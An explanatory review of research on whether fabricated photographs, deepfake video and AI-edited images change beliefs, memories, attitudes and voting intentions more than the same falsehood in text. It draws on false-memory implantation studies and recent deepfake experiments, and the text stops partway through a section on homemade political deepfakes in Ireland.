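# Whether generated images and video shift beliefs more than generated text

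## What it means for a picture to change a belief

Researchers who study modality and persuasion ask whether a message's modality, meaning its form (text, still image, audio, video, or a mix), changes what people come to believe. Psychologists have run experiments on the question for many decades. Interest grew once multimodal AI models, which take in or produce more than one modality, could generate photographs and film of events that never took place. The evidence is mixed on whether such a picture changes more minds than the same falsehood in writing, though many people assume it does. Results differ partly because researchers have defined and measured belief in different ways and have compared pictures with different alternatives.

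A picture can mislead without being made by AI. A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning to show something that did not happen. A cheapfake is a misleading clip made with ordinary editing. Decontextualised footage is authentic material presented as showing a different event. *Beyond Credibility*, a study of visual disinformation, distinguishes the three because they differ in how common they are and how much skill they take, and because viewers may perceive them differently even when the false claim is the same.

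### One falsehood, five outcomes

Suppose the mayor of Harwick, an invented town, has never taken a bribe, but somebody wants residents to think she has. One version of the lie is the headline "Harwick mayor took cash from developer". Another adds, under the headline, a generated photograph of the mayor accepting an envelope in a car park. A third is a generated twelve-second clip, with sound, in which she takes the envelope and asks the developer to keep quiet. A researcher can measure at least five things in residents who have seen one of these versions.

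Believability is how strongly people believe that the event took place. To measure it, the researcher shows them the item and asks how likely it is that the meeting in the car park happened. A misperception is a false factual belief that people hold after exposure. The researcher can detect it without mentioning the item, for example by asking whether the mayor has ever accepted money from a developer. A resident who judges the clip a crude forgery may still come away thinking there is some truth in the story. Another may have thought the mayor corrupt for years and would have answered yes without seeing the clip, so a study of misperceptions needs a group that never saw the accusation.

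An attitude is how far people agree with a position or like a person, usually measured on a rating scale. In Harwick, examples include approval of the mayor and support for the developer's housing scheme. A resident may believe everything the clip shows and still support the scheme. A false memory is a reported recollection of an event that did not happen or happened differently. For example, a resident might say months later that she remembers the day the scandal broke and where she was sitting when she heard.

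The last outcome is behaviour, such as sharing or voting. Sharing is a poor measure of belief because people also share things that amuse them or that they want a friend to check. Votes matter more, but they have many causes and ballots are secret, so experimenters usually measure stated intentions instead. A large effect on one of the five outcomes does not guarantee a large effect on the next. In experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, for example, video's advantage over text was only a third as large for attitudes and behaviour as for believability, MIT News reported.

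### More than text, compared with what

The claim that pictures persuade more than text also depends on what the comparison group saw. The weakest design compares a picture with nothing. If residents who watched the clip think worse of the mayor than residents who saw no message, the accusation itself may explain the whole difference, and a plain headline might have had the same effect.

A second design compares text plus a picture with the text alone. This resembles what people see in a news feed, and it isolates the effect of adding the picture. But the picture may or may not be evidence for the claim. The photograph of the envelope is evidence for the headline if people trust it. A stock portrait of the mayor at her desk is a non-probative photograph, meaning it relates to the claim but gives no evidence for it. Such photographs can still raise the share of people who judge a claim true,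 which psychologists call the truthiness effect.

Comparing video with matched text, a written version that carries the same information, comes closest to the popular question. But the two are hard to match. A transcript of the Harwick clip would include the mayor's words but omit the envelope, while a full description would mention details that a viewer might never notice.

Finally, a researcher can compare a fabricated video with an authentic one. Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Seeing Believing?* with a lecture on viruses, which they showed either as filmed or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. This design can measure how much credibility a video loses by being fabricated, but not whether either video would have shifted beliefs more than text.

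### Standard deviations and percentage points

Studies use different scales, so researchers often divide an effect by the spread of the answers:

effect in SD units = (average with picture − average with text) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) describes how far individual answers typically lie from the average. If answers on a scale from 0 to 100 have an SD of 30, an effect of 0.08 SD is 0.08 × 30 = 2.4 points. With an SD of 20, it would be 1.6 points.

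An average shift of 2.4 points may mean that everyone moved a little, or that one person in 25 moved by 60 points and the others didn't move. If the answers follow a bell curve centred on the middle of the scale, a shift of 0.08 SD moves about 3% of people across the midpoint. Whether that matters depends on how large the audience is and how close the vote is.

This report uses percentage points (pp) for shifts on a 0–100 scale and for differences between two percentages. If 28% of readers and 31% of viewers forward the Harwick story, the difference is 3 pp. A headline could instead report the same difference as a relative increase of about 11%.

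### Theories that favour pictures

The best-known theory is based on the realism heuristic, a mental shortcut Sundar described in 2008, by which people judge audiovisual messages to be truer to life than text because they contain richer sensory cues. *Seeing Is Believing* (2021), a study of false news on messaging services in India, found that users process video more superficially and therefore believe it more readily and share it. The heuristic most directly affects whether people believe a message, which in turn affects misperceptions and sharing. It predicts little about attitudes on its own, because a person who accepts that an event happened must also think it matters before their attitude changes.

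A related theory, processing fluency, holds that people tend to judge a message truer, and to like it more, when it is easy to take in. One proposed reason is that ease feels like familiarity. This would explain how a photograph can make a claim more believable without proving it. But the theory favours clear presentation rather than any particular modality, so a clear headline should be more persuasive than a blurry clip. When Wegmann and colleagues laid a faint double image over part of their lecture, viewers found it much harder to process (57 against 87 on a 100-point scale) and rated it somewhat less credible (5.8 against 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 7).

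Vividness is the oldest of these ideas, and the evidence for it has been the most discouraging. Nisbett and Ross defined vivid information as emotionally interesting, concrete and close to the audience in sensory, temporal or spatial terms. This covers pictures, testimonies and concrete words. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect of vividness on persuasion "weak if existent at all", despite the strong intuition that vivid messages persuade better. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, likewise reported that vividness often leaves attitudes unchanged and can help or harm persuasion. They proposed that vividness affects how much related information comes to mind, so the result depends on whether that information favours the message.

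A later meta-analysis gives more support to the intuition that vivid messages are more persuasive. *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness* (Blondé and Girandola, 2016) pooled the results of 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 SD more than pallid ones, and intentions by 0.39 SD more. Without outlying studies, the figures fell to 0.17 and 0.22. On the scale used above, with an SD of 30, the attitude effect drops from about nine points to about five.

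Even the lower figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without the underlying averages, and their plots to check for missing studies were lopsided, though the formal test was not significant. The effect was also no larger in the eight attitude experiments that compared verbal with pictorial or audiovisual material than in the rest. The analysis gives some support to Kisielius and Sternthal, because vividness helped more in studies where participants had more positive thoughts about the message, but only six studies had recorded those thoughts.

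In two experiments that Blondé and Girandola describe, participants rated the vivid message as more persuasive than the dull one, but it changed their attitudes no more. This may explain why the common assumption persists. Asking people which version of the Harwick story is more convincing could likewise fail to show which one changes their beliefs more.

People also remember pictures better than words, which psychologists call the picture superiority effect. If that advantage carries over to belief, the difference between the clip's effect and the headline's should grow over time, and a questionnaire given right after viewing would miss most of it. The pooled vividness studies partly fit this prediction, because effects were larger where participants recalled more. But in one experiment, photographs improved memory for the arguments and shifted judgments, and the improved memory did not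 cause the shift. Better memory for a picture could also contribute to false memories, if a resident remembers the scene in the car park but forgets that it came from a dubious post.

Emotional arousal is the remaining candidate. A clip of a frightened child may stir viewers more than a sentence about one, and stirred people may act before they reflect. This explanation most strongly predicts effects on sharing and on feelings about the person shown, and it doesn't require anyone to believe the clip. Chadwick reports in *New article*, his summary of an experiment on political deepfakes, that images and videos get more shares than text on social media. Arousal could explain this, but so could feeds that give pictures more room.

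### Theories that favour text, or neither

Text can carry more argument. At an ordinary speaking pace, the twelve-second Harwick clip has room for about thirty words, and a reader covers more than that in the same time. A written article can also give dates, sums of money and reasons, which may matter more than a face when someone is deciding whether to support a housing scheme. Adding a picture to the text takes none of this away, unless the picture distracts the reader. Frey and Eagly found in 1993 that listeners accepted an editorial less when its wording was concrete than when it was abstract, a difference that Blondé and Girandola calculated as 0.46 SD. Frey and Eagly thought the vivid wording had drawn attention away from the point of the message.

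Readers may also supply the pictures themselves. Someone who reads that the mayor took an envelope in a car park has to imagine the scene, and will probably picture a car park she knows. A generated photograph fixes the details, and some of them may look wrong to anyone who knows the town. If so, text should change beliefs at least as much as images do. This matters most for false memories, because a scene readers imagine for themselves could feel more like experience than a photograph made by someone else.

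Fakes also contain flaws that can give them away. In the experiment with the virus lecture, the version with both a synthetic face and a synthetic voice scored 5.64 for credibility, about half a standard deviation below the original's 6.18. A synthetic face or voice alone made no significant difference. Viewers of the fake learned as much about viruses as viewers of the original and found it about as easy to process, so fluency does not explain the lower credibility. Wegmann and colleagues ran this experiment in September 2023, using a single lecture and a face generated at 256 by 256 pixels.

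Generators have since improved a great deal. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) says the company's image tools make 4 billion pictures a week and describes edits that keep a character consistent between versions. The previous model, from September 2026, already kept the subjects of a user's reference photographs recognisable in new settings, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* warned that, without safeguards, its "heightened realism" could allow more convincing deepfakes. OpenAI adds metadata and an invisible watermark to its images, and its filters let through about 1% of a set of prompts written to break its rules. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that Google's newest video model makes clips of 3 to 15 seconds with lip-synchronised speech, which users can revise by conversation. MAGI-2, from the Chinese company Sand.ai, produces 30 seconds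 of high-definition video with dialogue, sound effects and music in one pass, according to *Sand.ai's MAGI-2 Makes 30 Seconds of 1080p Video With Sound* (Faisal, 2026). Such a clip costs 15 yuan, or about two US dollars, at the price of 0.5 yuan per second given in *Sand.ai发布MAGI-2视频生成模型* (魏 and 鲁, 2026). Sand.ai also plans to release the model's weights, which would let people run it on their own machines without the company's safeguards.

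Better generators weaken the prediction based on flaws but may strengthen the one based on suspicion, because audiences who know what the tools can do may discount everything they see. Among viewers of the unaltered virus lecture, 14% said it had been digitally altered and another 39% did not know. Chadwick and Cristian Vaccari showed 2,005 people in the United Kingdom one of three cuts of a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama. The deceptive cuts misled no more people than the cut that revealed that the video was fake, but they left more people unsure, and those who were unsure reported less trust in news on social media. Such suspicion can narrow the gap in belief between fake and authentic video by lowering belief in authentic video.

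The table gives each theory's prediction for a fabricated picture or clip compared with the same falsehood in text. Few of the theorists had all five outcomes in mind, so many entries are inferred from the mechanism they proposed.

| Theory | Believability | Misperception | Attitude | False memory | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism heuristic | Higher | Higher | Changes only if the event matters to the viewer | Higher | More sharing |
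| Ease of processing | Higher if the picture is clear | Higher | Slightly more liking | Higher, through familiarity | Small rise |
| Vividness | No firm prediction | Higher if people recall the message | Stronger | No firm prediction | Stronger intentions |
| Memory for pictures | Same at first | Lasts longer | Gap grows with time | Higher | Gap grows with time |
| Emotional arousal | No firm prediction | No firm prediction | Stronger towards people shown | No firm prediction | More sharing |
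| More argument in text | Same | Lower for complex claims | Weaker if the picture replaces words | No firm prediction | Weaker where people want reasons |
| Readers imagine for themselves | Same | Same | Same | Same or lower | No firm prediction |
| Flaws in fakes | Lower | Lower | Weaker | Lower | Less sharing |
| Suspicious audiences | Lower, for authentic video too | Lower | Weaker | Lower | Less sharing, less trust in news |

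Several of these mechanisms can work at once and in opposite directions. Realism may make a clip more persuasive while suspicion that it is fake makes it less so. If an experiment finds no difference between video and text, researchers can't tell from that result alone whether such effects cancelled out or were absent. They can find out by varying one factor at a time, for example by testing again after a delay or by telling half the viewers beforehand that some of the clips are fake.

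## Doctored photographs and false memories

The first experiment on doctored photographs and memory used an adapted form of memory implantation to study people's memories of their own childhoods. Loftus and Pickrell introduced memory implantation in 1995, when psychologists were arguing over whether suggestive therapy could create false memories of abuse. In the usual version, a relative supplies true stories about a participant's childhood and confirms that another event never happened. The researcher writes a short account of that event, presents it with the true stories as something the family remembers, and asks the participant to recall all the events in two or three interviews. Loftus and Pickrell's false story was about getting lost in a shopping mall, and 25% of their participants came to report memories of it.

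### The hot-air balloon

*A picture is worth a thousand lies* (Wade, Garry, Read and Lindsay, 2002) replaced the written story with a photograph. The participants were 20 students in New Zealand, aged 18 to 28. A relative of each student supplied family snapshots from when the student was between four and eight, and confirmed that the student had never been in a hot-air balloon. The researchers used Photoshop to cut the child and at least one family member out of a real picture and paste them into a balloon's basket. They put the doctored picture third in a booklet of four photographs. The other three showed real events, such as birthday parties and holidays.

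Wade interviewed each student three times over one to two weeks. At the first interview she asked for everything the student could remember about each picture. She told students who remembered nothing about the balloon that this was common, then led them through a guided-imagery exercise in which they closed their eyes, pictured themselves back in the basket, and thought about the weather, their companions and the view. The students took the booklet home and spent a few minutes each night trying to recall the balloon ride. The second interview repeated the imagery exercise, and the third followed the same plan as the first. Wade told the students that one picture was fake only after the third interview.

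Five raters sorted the transcripts into four categories. A student with a clear false memory reported remembering the ride and consistently added details that were not in the photograph. One with a partial false memory added feelings or companions but did not report remembering the ride. The raters classed students as trying to recall if they described mental images without calling them memories. The rest reported nothing. The raters agreed on 85% of cases and put the others in the most cautious category.

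At the end of the first interview, one student had a clear false memory and six had partial ones. By the third, four had clear false memories and six had partial ones, hence the study's well-known result that half the students "remembered" the ride. One of them said at first that they had never thought of having been in a balloon. A week or two later, the same student said the ride was at a local school and cost about ten dollars, and was fairly sure that their mother had stayed on the ground to take the photograph.

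The 50% figure combines students with very different levels of confidence. Of the ten who "remembered" the ride, four had clear memories and were on average 67% confident that it had happened. The other six had partial memories and averaged only 25%, so they tended to think it hadn't happened. For real events that the students recalled, average confidence was 91%. The 50% figure is also imprecise because there were only 20 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

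Fewer than 30% of the clauses in the students' accounts contained information visible in the photograph. The rest came from imagination, the imagery exercises and real experiences. At the first interview, several students reasoned that the ride must have happened because there was a photograph of it. The photograph seems to have worked mainly as proof, which gave them a reason to keep imagining. But everyone saw a photograph, so the study could not show whether a written story would have worked as well. Earlier experiments with written stories had produced false memories in about 30% of participants on average, but they used different events, interviewers and definitions of a memory.

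### The same ride in 45 words

In 2005, Garry and Wade compared doctored photographs with written accounts in a study of 44 participants. Each person received either a doctored photograph of the balloon ride or a written account of it, along with three real events, and tried to remember all four over a week. The 45-word account gave the participant's age at the time, named the relative who came along, and said that the balloon stayed low because its ropes were still attached. Participants who read the account were more likely to report false memories than those who saw the photograph.

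Of the childhood experiments, this one bears most directly on the popular assumption that pictures are more persuasive than text. Both groups received the same falsehood and tried to remember it over the same period. The main difference was whether they saw it in a photograph or read it. The written version produced more false memories, although the two versions were not perfectly matched, since the text also named the participant's home town and the photograph showed the participant's own face.

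Garry and Wade proposed a version of the theory that readers supply the pictures themselves. They suggested that people could fill in the written story with details of their own, such as a fairground they knew, and that the result felt familiar.

A later experiment gives the theory only partial support. In *Anchoring effects in the development of false childhood memories*, Wade, Garry and colleagues gave 53 people the doctored photograph and the text in random order, three to four days apart. At the first interview each group had seen only one format, so the researchers could repeat the earlier comparison. This time the text did not produce more false reports than the photograph. The researchers suggested two reasons. They had left out the name of the home town, and each of their booklets contained only photographs or only descriptions. Garry and Wade had mixed the two, which may have made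 the text seem easier to take in by contrast.

By the end of the week, people who had read the description first reported more false images and memories than people who had seen the photograph first. Judges also rated their belief in the ride as stronger, at 4.1 against 3.4 on a five-point scale. Of those who read first, 48% mentioned a mismatch between the photograph and what they had imagined, such as a basket of the wrong size or too many passengers, yet almost half of these people still reported a false memory. Nobody who saw the photograph first mentioned a mismatch. Since every participant eventually saw both formats, the experiment shows an advantage for starting with text but doesn't show one for text alone.

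Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016), in *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, collected 423 transcripts and coded them by a single standard. They found false memories in 25.9% of people who had seen a photograph of the false event and in 33.6% of people who had not. The difference of about 8 percentage points has a confidence interval from 0 to 16 and comes mostly from comparing people in different studies. All the doctored photographs showed a balloon ride, and the transcripts include those from the 2002 and 2005 experiments, so the analysis does not independently confirm their results. The childhood studies therefore provide no evidence that a photograph of a false event plants more memories than a description does, but the evidence that it plants fewer comes largely from one small experiment.

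### A real photograph beside a false story

An undoctored photograph has produced a much larger effect. Lindsay, Hagen and colleagues (2004), in *True Photographs and False Memories*, told 45 students a false story about their first or second year at school. The student and a friend had supposedly slipped Slime, a brightly coloured toy gel, into the teacher's desk, and the teacher had made them sit facing a wall for half an hour. The researchers got the real teacher's name from the parents and used it in the story. They gave 23 randomly chosen students their real class photograph from that year. All 45 did guided-imagery exercises and spent a week trying to remember the event.

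By the end, judges who did not know which students had received the photograph found false memories in 65.2% of students with it and 22.7% of those without it. The gap of 42 percentage points is large, but the groups were small, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 16 to 69 points. In the first session, before the week of effort, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. Students with the photograph were also more confident that the prank had happened, averaging the equivalent of about 43% on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 23% for the others.

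These results are compatible with Garry and Wade's because the two experiments used photographs differently. Garry and Wade's photograph replaced the text and depicted the false event, while the class photograph accompanied the text and showed only the children and their teacher. A later section covers non-probative photographs like this one, but for claims about the world rather than one's own past. Lindsay and colleagues proposed three explanations for the class photograph's effect: it may have left students free to imagine the prank while giving them real faces to put in it, it may have lent the story authority, and students may later have mixed remembered details of the picture with imagined ones. Extra effort is an unlikely cause, since the two groups reported working on the task about equally often.

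This suggests that an authentic picture attached to a false news story could have a stronger effect than a fabricated picture of the event, though none of the experiments discussed here compared the two directly. Lindsay and colleagues also warned that their result might not hold for other harmless childhood events.

### Believing and remembering

Believing that an event happened means accepting it as fact, whereas remembering it means mentally returning to it, usually with images that seem to come from one's own past. Everyone believes that they were born, though nobody remembers it. People can also vividly remember an event that they have learned never took place.

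Researchers have drawn the line between false memories and mental images in different places, which partly explains why their rates vary so much. Wade and colleagues found an average rate of 37% across 13 implantation studies, with a range from 0% to 81%, but those figures count people who reported mental images as well as people who reported memories. Lindsay and colleagues found that students with only images gave ratings closer to those of students with nothing to report than to those of students with memories. Many were speculating about what would probably have happened. Counting students with only images as having memories would raise the rates in the Slime experiment to 78% with the photograph and 45% without, and would narrow the gap from 42 percentage points to 33.

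Scoboria and colleagues recoded the old transcripts to get around this problem. They counted participants as having a false memory only if they at least moderately accepted that the event had happened, reported some mental imagery, and added some detail beyond the suggestion. Participants who later denied having a memory did not count, however vivid their accounts. By this standard, 30.4% of the 423 people had false memories, and nearly three-quarters of those memories were full or robust rather than partial. Another 23% accepted to some degree that the event had happened but did not remember it. A further 10% gave vivid accounts and then said they had no memory of the event, so an outside judge could easily have misclassified them.

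Brewin and Andrews (2016), in *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, averaged published results and got a lower figure. They estimated that implantation produces some experience of recollection in 47% of participants but full memories in only 15%, and concluded that people are less susceptible than psychologists had claimed. Scoboria and colleagues objected that averaging such different procedures gives little information about any one of them, since some of the conditions were controls or were meant to produce few false memories. Some of the recollections could also be of real events, as Scientific American's *People Likely Aren't as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* notes, and recoding cannot rule this out. A parent may not know about every prank at school, although it is harder to believe that a parent would forget a balloon ride.

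For political falsehoods, the argument about memory may matter less than it does in a courtroom. A voter in Harwick can believe that the mayor took a bribe without remembering seeing it. Two of the studies that Scoboria and colleagues pooled asked participants how strongly they believed in the false event. Half of the answers were above the midpoint of the scale and 28% were at the top, and belief was about as strong among people with no false memory as among people with a robust one. Scoboria and colleagues also cite research on false suggestions about food, in which belief alone changed what people did. Counting only false memories therefore underestimates how many people a fabricated event has misled. But these studies did not measure whether photographs and text produce different amounts of belief without memory.

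### What the interviewer adds

In the pooled transcripts, false memories also depended on other parts of the procedure. The table gives the share of people with false memories in conditions with and without three of them.

| Feature of the procedure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal details in the suggestion, such as a teacher's name | 39.6% | 24.0% |
| Instructions to imagine the event | 37.3% | 19.0% |
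| A photograph depicting the event | 25.9% | 33.6% |

Scoboria and colleagues did not assign people to these conditions, and the studies differed in other ways, so the gaps do not isolate causal effects. Instructions to imagine the event were associated with a false-memory rate 18 percentage points higher, while photographs were associated with a lower rate, by less than half as much. The rate was 46.1% in studies that used personal details and imagination but no photograph of the event, compared with 26.3% in the other studies.

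Someone scrolling through a news feed has no researcher telling them that their family vouches for the story, saying that forgetting is normal, or calling four days later to encourage more effort, as happened in the Slime experiment. Rates of 50% or 65% therefore can't be used to forecast what a fake photograph would do online. Differences between randomly assigned groups apply online somewhat better, because both groups had the same interviewer, but even these may depend on a week of deliberate imagining.

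Participants may also have told the interviewer what they thought she wanted to hear. Wade and Laney (2008), in *Time to rewrite your autobiography?*, argue that this is not the main explanation. Participants often show surprise when they learn the truth, and in one experiment on false memories of loving asparagus, 40% of those who received the suggestion formed false memories, although only 8% of participants worked out the purpose. The evidence from the Slime experiment is less clear. When the researchers revealed that one of the three events was false, 42 of the 45 students correctly guessed which one. The guess was easy because it was the only event they had spent the week struggling to recall, and some who guessed correctly were still astonished to hear that it had never happened.

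### Public events

Studies of public events don't involve participants' families and require much less interviewing. Sacchi, Agnoli and Loftus (2007) showed 299 people in Italy either original or doctored photographs of two protests. They had added a crowd to a picture of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square in 1989, and riot police and a masked protester to a picture of a peaceful march in Rome in 2003. People who saw the doctored Beijing picture gave higher estimates of how many took part. Those who saw the doctored Rome picture recalled more violence, injuries and damage, and said they were less likely to join a protest in future. A single viewing changed people's answers, but they answered soon afterward, so some may have been describing the picture rather than their memory of the news. The study also didn't give anyone the same false details in writing.

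Frenda and colleagues (2013) had a far larger sample of 5,269 people. Each person answered questions about three real political events and one of five invented ones, and each invented event came with a photograph. About half said the invented event had happened, and 27% said they had seen it on the news. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to remember Barack Obama shaking hands with Iran's president, and liberals were more likely to remember George W. Bush on holiday with a baseball star during Hurricane Katrina.

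The photographs may have contributed little to those rates, because Frenda and colleagues had no group that read about the invented events without seeing the photographs. A question alone can lead people to make similar claims. Brewin and Andrews describe a Dutch study in which Smeets and colleagues asked about film of the assassination of the politician Pim Fortuyn. No such film exists, yet two-thirds of participants appeared to say that they remembered it. When the researchers questioned people more closely, 80% of these statements turned out to express a belief that the film existed rather than a memory of watching it. The same could be true of many of the 27% who said they had seen the invented events on the news.

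Nash (2018) tested whether a doctored photograph has to be convincing to change beliefs. In three experiments, he showed people pictures of the 2012 Olympic torch relay in London or the 2011 royal wedding, some of them doctored to include protesters and unrest. Convincing fakes and obvious ones had similarly small effects on what people believed about the events. This counts against the idea that a photograph changes beliefs because viewers accept it as proof, as the balloon students seemed to do. A crude fake may still bring unrest to mind and make it feel familiar. A sentence about protesters might do that too, but Nash compared pictures with other pictures, not with text.

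### Doctored video, and video that people only hear about

Nash and Wade (2009) tested memories of events from the same afternoon rather than from childhood. According to Wade and Laney, a camera filmed participants as they answered quiz questions on a computer and bet pretend money on their answers. A green tick meant they should take money from a bank, and a red cross meant they should pay it back. Two hours later, the experimenter accused them of taking money when they should have returned it, once in the first experiment and three times in the second, and said they would lose their payment for taking part.

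Half the participants then watched a doctored film in which the researchers had changed a green tick to a red cross, so that an honest move looked like cheating. The experimenter told the other half only that such a film existed. Almost everyone who watched it confessed. People sometimes confess just to end an unpleasant conversation, so the researchers also had a confederate ask participants what had happened. Over 70% of the viewers told the confederate they had made the mistake. Viewers confessed with less resistance than people who had only heard about the film, and more of them came to believe they had done it.

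Wade, Green and Nash (2010) used a similar game to test whether people would accuse someone else. Each of 60 participants played beside a partner who was secretly working with the researchers. The experimenter later said that the partner had cheated, and asked the participant to sign a statement saying they had seen it. Before being asked, one group watched a doctored film of the cheating, a second was told that film of it existed, and a third heard nothing about a film. Those who watched the doctored film were about three times as likely to sign as the other two groups.

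Comparing people who watched the film with people who were only told about it separates the effect of seeing the film from the effect of the accusation, which the balloon study could not do. Both groups heard the same accusation from the same person, who said that the same proof existed, and seeing the film still mattered a good deal in these experiments. The accusation was also easy to believe, at least in the first game, where a player could take money by mistake during a long run of questions and not notice. And the film was a genuine recording apart from one altered symbol, so there was little for a viewer to catch.

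Telling people that a film exists is a poor substitute for giving them text with the same content. The viewers learned exactly which move was in dispute and what had been on the screen, while the others had only a general charge from an experimenter who might have been bluffing. A fairer comparison would use a printed computer log listing the question, the red cross and the money that the player took. If people who read the log confessed as readily as people who watched the film, the detail and apparent authority of the evidence would explain the effect, rather than the use of video.

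## AI-edited images, deepfakes and false memories

Nash and Wade altered their film by hand. Since 2021, researchers have run memory experiments with images and video made by machine learning, and a group at University College Cork has also tested participants who only read the falsehood, a comparison the doctored-film experiments lacked. Most of these experiments involve public events or films. Participants typically see the fake once, without a relative vouching for it or a week of guided imagery.

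### Editing a picture that people have already seen

In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing an altered copy of a photograph changes what people remember of the original. They gave 200 adults in the United States two minutes to look through 24 photographs, including pictures of politicians, views from a trip and a portrait of an astronaut. The participants then played Pac-Man for two minutes before seeing a second set, which the researchers had told them would be "filtered" versions of the first.

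The second set differed between four groups of about 50 people. The control group saw the original photographs again. Another group saw a set in which the researchers had altered 12 of the 24 photographs with Photoshop's AI tools, for example by adding a military vehicle or removing signs of melting ice. The other two groups saw five-second videos made with Luma's Dream Machine, an AI generator, one group from the original photographs and the other from the edited ones.

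Everyone then answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether it had shown a military presence. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and the researchers counted each wrong answer as a false memory. The table covers the 12 photographs that had edited versions and shows confidence in wrong answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Second set | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
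|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 18.9% | 66.2% | 4.5 |
| Videos of the originals | 23.7% | 58.2% | 4.4 |
| Edited photographs | 31.4% | 53.9% | 5.0 |
| Videos of the edited photographs | 38.7% | 43.8% | 5.4 |

Editing the photographs raised the share of wrong answers by 12 to 15 percentage points, a statistically significant effect. Turning them into video raised it by 5 to 7 points, which was not significant. However, people who saw videos of the edited photographs gave significantly fewer correct answers than people who saw the edited photographs themselves, and were significantly more confident in their wrong answers. Movement therefore probably adds to the effect of the edit.

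The control group got 19% of the questions wrong without seeing anything false, so many of the errors in the other groups were probably ordinary forgetting or guessing. Someone who has seen a scene both with and without a military vehicle can also lose track of which version came first, without having a vivid memory of the vehicle. Some participants may give the answer they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, found that misleading details have a robust effect on memory but that demand effects account for part of that effect.

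Every picture in the second set was labeled as enhanced, but the edits still misled people. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue that such labels may not be enough to protect people's memories. But the experiment had no group without labels, so it can't show whether the labels reduced the number of errors.

The experiment had no text group either. A written claim that the original photograph had shown soldiers might have misled as many people as the edited picture did. Loftus and Palmer found in 1974 that people who had watched a film of a car crash were more likely to report broken glass if they were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other rather than "hit" each other. The film showed no broken glass. In another experiment at the MIT Media Lab, where Pataranutaporn works, people interviewed by chatbots about a crime were misled in 36.4% of their answers. That is close to the 38.7%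 for videos of edited photographs, although the two experiments used different events and questions.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also called for research on people who edit their own pictures. *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026) examines generative photo editing as an experience of remembering, rather than how many details people get wrong.

### Invented news stories and film remakes

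*Deepfake false memories* (Murphy and Flynn, 2022) reports two experiments with 682 people, who saw fake news stories as text alone, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake video. Because every version included text, the experiments measured the effect of adding a picture or video. Participants rated the deepfakes as convincing, dangerous and unethical, and some reported false memories after watching them. But the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone or text with a photograph.

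According to a reader's summary, 1Cademy's *Experiment 1 in "Deepfake False Memories" Results* (2021), a story about the film *The Shining* produced more false memories with either a photograph or a deepfake than with text alone. A story about Barack Obama did not, and more people recognised it as fake. Even the *Shining* result is weak evidence that deepfakes are especially powerful, because a still photograph also increased false memories.

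Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *Face/Off*, tested whether people would report remembering film remakes that don't exist. The 436 participants each read short descriptions of six remakes, two of them invented, and also watched clips of three. The clips of the invented remakes were deepfakes that YouTube and Reddit users had made by putting new actors' faces into existing films. The table shows how many participants reported remembering each invented remake.

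| Invented remake | Text and deepfake | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Marvel*, with Charlize Theron | 75% | 70% |
| *Indiana Jones*, with Chris Pratt | 42% | 44% |
| *The Matrix*, with Will Smith | 39% | 45% |
| *The Shining*, with Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie | 40% | 39% |

None of the differences between formats is statistically significant, and the averages are almost identical, at 49.0% with the deepfake and 49.5% without it. The choice of film mattered much more. Overall, 73% of participants reported remembering the *Captain Marvel* remake and 40% reported remembering the remake of *The Shining*, a gap of 33 percentage points, while the largest gap between formats was 6 points.

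These rates are high partly because the researchers counted people as remembering the remake even if they said they had heard of it but never seen it, which was true of anyone who had just read the description. A stricter measure would have given lower rates and might have shown a difference between formats that this one did not detect.

A second measure in the same experiment avoids this problem. The researchers told participants that some of the films might be invented and asked them to rate how likely each was to be real, from 0 to 100. A genuine clip raised the average rating for real remakes from 61.7 to 70.8, but a deepfake did not raise the rating for invented ones, which was 30.1 with text alone and 29.0 with a deepfake. Flaws in the deepfakes may explain the difference, since participants gave them average scores of only 50 to 72 out of 100 for how convincing they were.

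Murphy and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined the films for themselves. Garry and Wade proposed a similar explanation for the balloon story, which produced false memories in 80% of readers, compared with 50% of people who saw the photograph. But Murphy and colleagues found no advantage for text in the film experiment, and they did not measure how much anyone imagined.

### Homemade deepfakes of Irish politicians

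Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, tested whether an amateur could make effective political deepfakes. They asked a first-year undergraduate to make some quickly with tools he could find online. He had no specialised training or equipment, according to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025).

The participants were 443 people living in Ireland. They first saw a true story about the politician Micheál Martin visiting Gaza. They then saw an invented, damaging story about either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, followed by a true story about the other politician. The invented story took the form of text, audio, or video with a headline and text. After each item, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote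 for them.

False memories of the invented event were least common with text, at 6%. The rate was 14% with audio, 14% with video made using free tools, and 25% with better-looking video made using a paid service. The gap between the two kinds of video was 11 percentage points, larger than the 8-point gap between the free video and text.

Despite these figures, Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes "were not consistently more effective than simple text". One reason is that audio alone produced as many false memories as the free video. The effects on political opinions were also modest, and in one of the two stories, which targeted McDonald, the deepfakes did not change voting intentions. Hedrih reports that willingness to vote for Harris fell by 23% after the paid-service video and by 31% after the audio.

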